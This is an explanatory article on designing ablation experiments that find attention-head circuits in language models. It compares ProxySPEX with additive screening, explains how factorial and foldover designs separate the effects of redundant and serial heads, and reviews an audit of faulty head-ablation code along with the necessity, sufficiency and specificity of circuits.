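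However, the features were words and image patches, so the result may not hold for attention heads. A high score also doesn't mean one-at-a-time ablation would find the interactions. For example, the redundant pair scores 100% because A, B and AB have equal coefficients, even though ablating either head alone does nothing.

### Ninety-six heads at a time

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the high-school US history task from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. They ran separate experiments on three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads. Each experiment used 5,000 masks and took about two and a half hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

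Each mask ablated about 48 heads, which is half the group but less than 5% of the model. Limiting the search to three layers therefore reduces the risk of a floor effect while still testing combinations thoroughly. On average, 1,250 masks ablated each pair of heads together. In the whole-model experiments with random masks, most pairs were never ablated together.

The goal was to prune as many heads as possible with little loss of accuracy. Butler and colleagues chose heads using 120 of the 231 questions and tested the pruned models on the other 111. They compared ProxySPEX with a Lasso fitted to the same kind of data, and with the best of 5,000 random choices of heads to keep. ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy at all three pruning levels and in all three groups of layers. In the 2026 summary, Butler, Kang and colleagues add that pruning with ProxySPEX can raise accuracy on this task.

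A constructed example shows why interactions matter for pruning. Heads A and B are a redundant pair with d = 4, head C contributes 1.5 logits, and pruning keeps two of the three heads. With half the heads missing, the main effects are 2, 2 and 1.5, so an additive model keeps A and B and loses 1.5 logits. A model that includes the interaction keeps C and one head of the pair, and loses no logits.

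The experiment covers only one school subject, and each test question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so a small lead could be noise. The Lasso baseline had no interaction terms, although Kang and colleagues note that with few enough features, one can list the low-order interactions and give them all to the Lasso. For 96 heads, a model with every pair has 4,657 coefficients, fewer than the 5,000 runs in each experiment. Comparing ProxySPEX with that model would show whether the trees have any advantage beyond including pairs.

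### More interaction in later layers

The fitted coefficients also show how much of the variation comes from interactions, measured by spectral energy (the sum of the squared coefficients). In layers 1–3, most of the energy came from single-head effects. Interactions had a much larger share in the deeper groups, and most of that share came from interactions between heads in the same layer.

Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so removing one does not change the output of the others. An interaction between them must arise afterwards, for example from normalization, later layers, or the threshold between right and wrong answers.

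The experiment's ablation method could also contribute. Butler and colleagues set the ablated heads to zero, then scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads to compensate. If a mask kept half the heads in a layer, for example, they doubled the outputs of those heads. Removing a head therefore amplified the others in its layer, by an amount that depended on how many were already missing. This could create interactions within a layer, but the rescaling applied to all three groups, so it doesn't by itself explain why interactions grew with depth. Repeating the experiment without rescaling would test whether it contributed.

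Searching the layers in groups also leaves out most pairs of heads. Dividing the model's 32 layers into groups of three would take eleven experiments and about 55,000 runs, but would miss the 91% of pairs that span two groups. For example, if a head had a backup several layers later, no experiment would ablate both.

### Do task heads require interactions?

Bair and colleagues argue that one can find the heads a task depends on without modeling interactions. They compared ProxySPEX with their own additive method on Llama 3.1 8B, using school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They had each method select five heads, then measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after zeroing all five.

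| Method | Runs | Heads searched | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 500 | 96 | −41.9 | −61.2 | +4.7 |
| Additive | 300 | 1,024 | −41.1 | −61.2 | −1.1 |
| Additive | 100 | 1,024 | −34.1 | −46.1 | −1.0 |

The additive method matched ProxySPEX while using fewer runs and searching more than ten times as many heads. For practical purposes, this supports the argument, because a researcher who wants to disable a skill by removing a few heads may not need to know how those heads interact.

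However, it is a weak comparison of the methods. Bair and colleagues had limited computing resources, so they gave ProxySPEX 500 runs, a tenth of what the original study used for each group of layers. But the smaller search space favored ProxySPEX, because layers 14 to 16 contain L16H21 and L15H13, the two heads that cause most of the damage on this task, and exclude the universal heads near the start of the model. The results don't show which of these two differences matters more.

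The results also vary between runs. Elsewhere in the same paper, the additive method with 300 masks lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 52.4 points, compared with 41.1 here. That 11.3-point gap is much larger than the 0.8-point gap between the two methods.

The most important limitation is the test itself. Ablating L16H21 and L15H13 already lowers accuracy by 35 points, so any method that finds both will do well, whether or not it detects any interactions. Finding a redundant pair helps only if both heads are among the final five. Because those five heads are ablated together, the score doesn't measure whether a method identifies which of them can replace each other.

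The two groups also had different goals. Bair and colleagues wanted to find a few heads whose loss does the most damage, and single strong heads are often enough for that. Butler and colleagues wanted to remove many heads safely, which requires knowing when one head can compensate for the loss of another. Bair and colleagues describe the methods as complementary and say that either can be useful, depending on the setting and budget.

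### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would give both methods the same heads, the same number of runs and several random seeds. The share of heads ablated could differ between methods, since an additive model works best when few heads are missing and ProxySPEX needs masks that ablate pairs of heads together. The test should also include a Lasso with pair terms as a third method.

The test should then measure how well each method predicts the damage from new masks that ablate different fractions of the heads. Some of these fractions should be large, because masks that ablate few heads hardly test redundancy. For the strongest interactions reported, researchers should ablate each head alone and then both together, and do the same for randomly chosen pairs as a control. Pruning and targeted damage need separate scores because they depend on different information.

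GPT-2 small would be a good place to start. Its last three layers have only 36 heads, which include all three name movers, their eight backups and the two heads that lower the correct name's logit. A resolution V design for 36 heads needs at least 667 runs, few enough to estimate every pair interaction directly and compare the estimates with each method's list. The estimates would still depend on interactions of three or more heads being small, so the comparison should also include some larger joint ablations.

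## Testing every subset of a short list, and wording the claim

Once a screen has cut a thousand heads down to five, ablating every subset of them becomes practical. Five heads have 31 non-empty subsets. Those 31 ablations and a run of the intact model make a full factorial experiment of 32 runs, in which no two effects among the five heads share a column. Quirke tested his short lists this way.

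### All 31 subsets of five heads

Quirke tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on six prompt families of 25 prompts each, giving 18 combinations of model and family. Damage is the fall in log-probability, measured in nats (natural-log units).

For each combination, he ranked heads by selectivity (the damage to the target family minus the largest damage to any other) and kept the top five. He rates 13 of the 18 sets as cleanly selective. Two others (factual recall in Qwen and digit properties in Mistral) also did broader damage, and three (dates and comparisons in Qwen, and arithmetic in Mistral) failed. The ratings are somewhat loose, since the set for dates in Llama counts as clean even though it damaged dates by 1.206 nats and another family by 0.721.

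The Mistral arithmetic set failed mainly because of one head, L0H29. Ablating it alone lowered arithmetic by 0.877 nats, but it also lowered another family by nearly the same amount.

Testing all the subsets for one model and family took 45 to 90 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The paper reports the single-head and joint damages, but not all 31 values. The table compares them for arithmetic and digit properties, using sums calculated from the published figures.

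| Model and family | Largest single damage | Sum of the five single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.258 | 0.385 | 0.364 |
| Qwen, digits | 0.154 | 0.286 | 0.242 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.042 | 0.184 | 0.166 |
| Llama, digits | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.545 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 0.877 | 1.062 | 0.951 |
| Mistral, digits | 0.175 | 0.718 | 0.543 |

One head, L23H12, dominates the Qwen arithmetic set, while the damage in the Llama digit set is spread over all five heads. In all six sets, the joint damage is 5% to 24% less than the sum of the individual damages. Redundant heads would make the joint damage larger than the sum, so the interactions in these sets are, on balance, serial.

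But that is weak evidence against redundancy in the models, because Quirke chose heads that do damage when ablated alone. A fully redundant head does no damage when ablated alone, so it could hardly have been chosen.

### What the full table gives

A constructed three-head circuit shows how to read such a table. Heads A and B are a redundant pair with d = 4 logits, and head C independently contributes 2 logits.

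| Heads ablated | Damage |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 2 |
| A and B | 4 |
| A and C | 2 |
| B and C | 2 |
| A, B and C | 6 |

A's main effect is (0 + 4 + 2 + 6)/4 − (0 + 0 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2, and the interaction of A and B is (0 + 2 + 4 + 6)/4 − (0 + 0 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. The other interactions are all 0.

A head's leave-one-out loss is the damage from ablating the whole list minus the damage from ablating every other head on it. For A, this is 6 − 2 = 4.

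| Head | Damage when ablated alone | Main effect | Leave-one-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The main effects are equal, but the other two columns differ. If a head's leave-one-out loss is larger than its damage alone, other heads on the list can compensate for it. In a serial pair, the damage alone is larger, at 4, and the leave-one-out loss is 0. For C, which doesn't interact with the others, the two figures are the same.

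Quirke's test of exact answers on 120 arithmetic prompts allows this comparison for L23H12 in Qwen. Ablating L23H12 alone lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, and ablating all five heads lowered it by 10.0. Ablating the other four raised accuracy by 0.8 points, so the leave-one-out loss for L23H12 is 10.8 points. The difference between 9.2 and 10.8 is only two prompts, so there is little sign that the other four heads compensate for L23H12 or depend on it.

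Many studies stop before completing such a table. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* ablated its four first-layer heads one at a time and all together, and found that the joint loss was nearly twice the sum of the individual losses. Ten more runs, for the six pairs and four triples, would have shown which heads were responsible for the excess.

### Heads outside the list

A full factorial experiment on five heads keeps every other head intact in all 32 runs, so it can't show that a head dropped by the screen matters or detect interactions between the five heads and any others.

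The three name movers in GPT-2 small are an example of how serious this can be, because their backups hide most of the damage. A complete eight-run experiment on the name movers alone would show only a small joint damage, with no data to explain why. Even without aliasing, a researcher could easily conclude from the results that the name movers hardly matter.

The ranking rule also determines which heads can get on the list. Heads L16H21 and L15H13 account for most of the damage that Bair and colleagues found on school mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. Neither is on Quirke's arithmetic list for the related Llama 3 8B, probably because selectivity penalizes heads that several tasks share. L16H21 ranks first on his list for clock times, and L15H13 ranks fifth for dates, where ablating it does 0.787 nats of damage but its selectivity is only 0.064. Ranking by selectivity suits a search for specialized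 heads, but it can leave out heads that arithmetic needs.

### Adding runs to separate two effects

After running a fraction, a researcher can often resolve an ambiguity without running all the remaining subsets. In the earlier four-run design with C = AB, where A and B are redundant and C is idle, four circuits fit the damages: a redundant pair (AB, AC or BC), or three heads that are all redundant with each other.

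The best next run is one whose damage would differ between these circuits. Ablating only A and B does 4 logits of damage if they are the pair, and none in the other three circuits. If the damage is 0, the next run ablates only A and C. If that also does no damage, ablating only B and C distinguishes the last two circuits. Identifying the circuit therefore takes one to three extra runs.

Here the first extra run gives 4. Together with the intact model, it also shows that ablating C changes nothing when A and B are both present or both missing. C could still matter when exactly one of A and B is missing, so a researcher who doesn't want to assume that one of the four circuits is correct also needs the last two runs, which complete the full experiment.

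For larger designs, reversing a single head is often more useful than reversing all of them. Li and Lin (2003) state in *Optimal Foldover Plans for Two-Level Fractional Factorial Designs* that a word stays in the defining relation of the combined runs only if the researcher reversed an even number of its letters. Reversing only D in the seven-head design therefore removes every word that contains D. After eight more runs, D's main effect and its six pair interactions no longer share columns with other main effects or pairs. Other heads benefit less. For example, A still shares a column with CE and FG.

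In the eight-head design, every word has an even number of letters, so reversing all the heads produces the same 16 runs. Reversing A alone separates AB from CG, DH and EF, but those three remain aliased with each other. Li and Lin compared plans for 77 designs with 16 or 32 runs, and for 52 of them found a better choice than reversing every factor.

*On the Use of Semi-folding in Regular Blocked Two-level Factorial Designs* describes a method by Mee and Peralta that repeats only half of the original runs, with one or more factors reversed. The combined design can generally estimate as many pair interactions as a full foldover can.

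NIST's *Improving fractional factorial design resolution*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, recommends partial foldovers to break up specific aliases. *Chapter 8. Supplemental Text Material*, a supplement to a textbook on experimental design, gives an example with five factors in eight runs. The large effects were A, B, D and the sum BC + DE. A full foldover would have left BC and DE aliased, but adding four well-chosen runs separated them. However, a partial foldover leaves some columns correlated, which makes the estimates less precise.

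The four runs formed a separate block, in case conditions had changed since the first eight. Ablation runs on the same model and prompts don't need this precaution.

For a foldover with added runs, *Powerful Foldover Designs* (2025) recommends estimating main effects from the foldover runs alone, so that pair interactions don't bias the estimates, and then estimating the interactions from all the runs.

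If the researcher suspects a particular pair of backups, the simplest test is to ablate each head alone and then both together. Every other head stays in place, so no interaction with a third head can affect the result.

*A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (2017) proposes ways to separate aliased effects by reanalyzing the existing data, challenging the usual belief that this always takes more runs. Reanalysis alone can't settle the three-head example, because preferring any of the four circuits requires an assumption.

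### An intervention that removes the wrong thing

All of these designs assume that "head A ablated" means what it says. Huang audited an existing implementation in which it didn't.

To ablate a head, the code must zero the head's vector before the layer's output matrix spreads it across the channels of the residual stream. The implementation Huang found instead zeroed a head-sized block of channels after this step, when the contributions of all the heads were already mixed.

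A constructed layer with two heads and two channels shows the difference. Head A adds (3, 1) and head B adds (1, 2), so the output is (4, 3). Correctly ablating A leaves (1, 2). Setting the first channel to zero leaves (0, 3), which still contains part of A's contribution and has lost part of B's.

Huang compared the two methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The task was to repeat a list of four random words, with the model supplying the last one. The two sets of head effects correlated at 0.057, and the methods' top five heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap.

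No experimental design can correct this error. A design controls which settings appear together, and the analysis estimates the effects of whatever those settings did to the model. With the faulty code, a full factorial experiment would give complete and unaliased estimates for blocks of channels, but they would be labeled as estimates for heads. Repeating the runs would reproduce the same estimates exactly. Ablating a whole layer wouldn't reveal the error either, because removing all the heads gives the same result as removing all the channels, apart from a constant that the layer adds.

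Researchers have to catch the error in the code. Huang's tests check that the intervention sets exactly one head's slice to zero before the output matrix, leaves the other slices unchanged, and has no effect once removed.

Some differences in definition matter less. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from ordinary zero ablation and from a version that keeps the intact model's attention patterns. The second method runs the model once to record every head's attention weights, then reuses those weights while ablating the chosen heads. Later heads still receive changed information, but they attend to the same positions as before.

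### Matched random controls

With the corrected code, Huang chose five heads using half of the 200 copying prompts and measured their effects on the other half. Huang used log-probability as the response because accuracy was near its maximum on copying and zero on the arithmetic comparison task.

| Heads | Average damage on held-out copying prompts |
|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 nats |
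| Random sets of five | 0.029 nats |
| Random sets from the same layers | 0.051 nats |

None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the selected heads. The layer-matched sets are the stricter control because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers. Huang also excluded the selected heads from the layer-matched sets.

It is much less clear whether the effect is specific to copying. The selected heads did 0.139 nats more damage on copying than on arithmetic, but about 8% of the random sets showed a difference at least as large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. On DistilGPT2, however, the selected heads were clearly more specific than random sets.

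Huang ablated heads one at a time and averaged the effects, for both the selected heads and the controls. The audit therefore supports a claim about the average individual effect of the five heads, but not about how they interact. Huang also used only zero ablation and one split of the prompts, and both models belong to the same family.

### From the claim to the design

How much testing a claim needs depends on its wording. The table applies when the intervention is correct and the measure of damage is continuous. In it, k is the number of heads on the short list and m is the number in the claim.

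| Claim | Effects that must be unaliased | Cheapest design |
|---|---|---|
| "This head matters" | The head's own effect, from interactions among other heads | Two runs that differ only in this head |
| "This head does not matter" | The head's main effect and every interaction that involves it | All 2^k subsets of the list |
| "These heads back each other up" | The interaction among them, from their separate effects and from interactions with other heads | m + 2 runs: none ablated, all ablated, and all but one ablated, keeping each head in turn |
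| "These heads work in sequence" | The pair's interaction, from its separate effects and from any floor | Four runs for a pair, plus one to check for a floor |
| "This set is the circuit" | Every effect within the set, and the effects of the heads outside it | All 2^m subsets, one run with everything else ablated, and matched random sets |

The first two claims need different amounts of evidence. If two runs differ only in head A and give different damages, A matters in at least that situation. To show that A doesn't matter, a researcher has to find no difference for any combination of the other heads, which takes 16 comparisons for a list of five. Even then, the claim covers only those five heads. The seven-head design contains no such comparison, because any two of its runs differ in four heads.

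Ablating each head in a whole list one at a time provides the two runs for each head but misses redundant heads. A resolution IV design can find redundant heads from their main effects if interactions among three or more heads are small.

The test for backup heads is the same one used in group screening to find redundant heads within a block. It is reliable as long as removing more heads never improves performance.

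A floor can make any pair of strong heads look like a serial pair. The fifth run therefore ablates one of the two heads together with another head known to contribute separately. If the damage increases, the model wasn't at its floor.

Even without a floor, the interaction shows only that the task needs both heads. It doesn't show whether one feeds the other, which depends on the connection between them. Two heads in the same layer can't feed each other. For heads in different layers, the method from *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* offers a partial test. If the earlier head only affects where the later one attends, ablating the earlier head while keeping the original attention patterns should do little damage.

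A claim is easier to check if it specifies the intervention, the prompts and the state of the other heads. For the constructed redundant pair, it could read: "On these prompts, with all other heads intact, zeroing A or B alone does not lower the logit difference, and zeroing both lowers it by 4." Calling A and B "the circuit" would claim much more than those four runs support.

### Necessary, sufficient and specific

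Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, distinguish two standard tests of a circuit. A circuit is necessary if removing it degrades performance, and sufficient if it can reproduce the behavior alone. A circuit can pass either test and fail the other. With the rest of the model intact, either head of a redundant pair is sufficient for the task, but neither is necessary. In a serial pair, each head is necessary, but neither is sufficient without the other.

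Ablating every subset of five heads tests necessity. To test sufficiency in GPT-2 small, a researcher would have to ablate the other 139 heads. With zero ablation, performance would probably be at its minimum whichever five heads remained, so the replacement value matters even more in this test than in a screen. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation when they removed everything outside their name circuit. Unless the researcher also ablates the feed-forward blocks, passing such a test shows only that the heads are sufficient with those blocks in place.

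A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks in five models. They ranked components by two gradient-based methods, took the top 10% for each example, and kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples. For five of the six tasks, ablating the circuit clearly did more damage than ablating the same number of random components of the same types.

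They then compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one ranking method and 5.4 with the other. A floor effect could partly explain the small difference, since two ablations that both bring accuracy close to zero look equally damaging. But the circuits also overlapped heavily. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen of these were feed-forward blocks and only three were heads, so the result is weaker evidence about circuits made of heads alone.

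Necessity also does not show what a head computes. Ablating Quirke's set for clock times in Qwen damaged its target family by 1.875 nats and no other family by more than 0.486. The set's leading head, L0H0, seemed a good candidate for carrying the instruction to add or subtract. Restoring the head's original output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it.

Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209 nats, but copying from another prompt with the same operation raised it by 1.338. The head was evidently carrying general information about the source prompt, and the results showed no effect specific to addition.

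He tested heads this way in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, and none transferred a computation cleanly. He doesn't conclude that no such head exists. In a separate check on Qwen, adding a known task signal raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite. His transfer tests used prompts that already specified an operation, so a real instruction in a head might have failed to override it.
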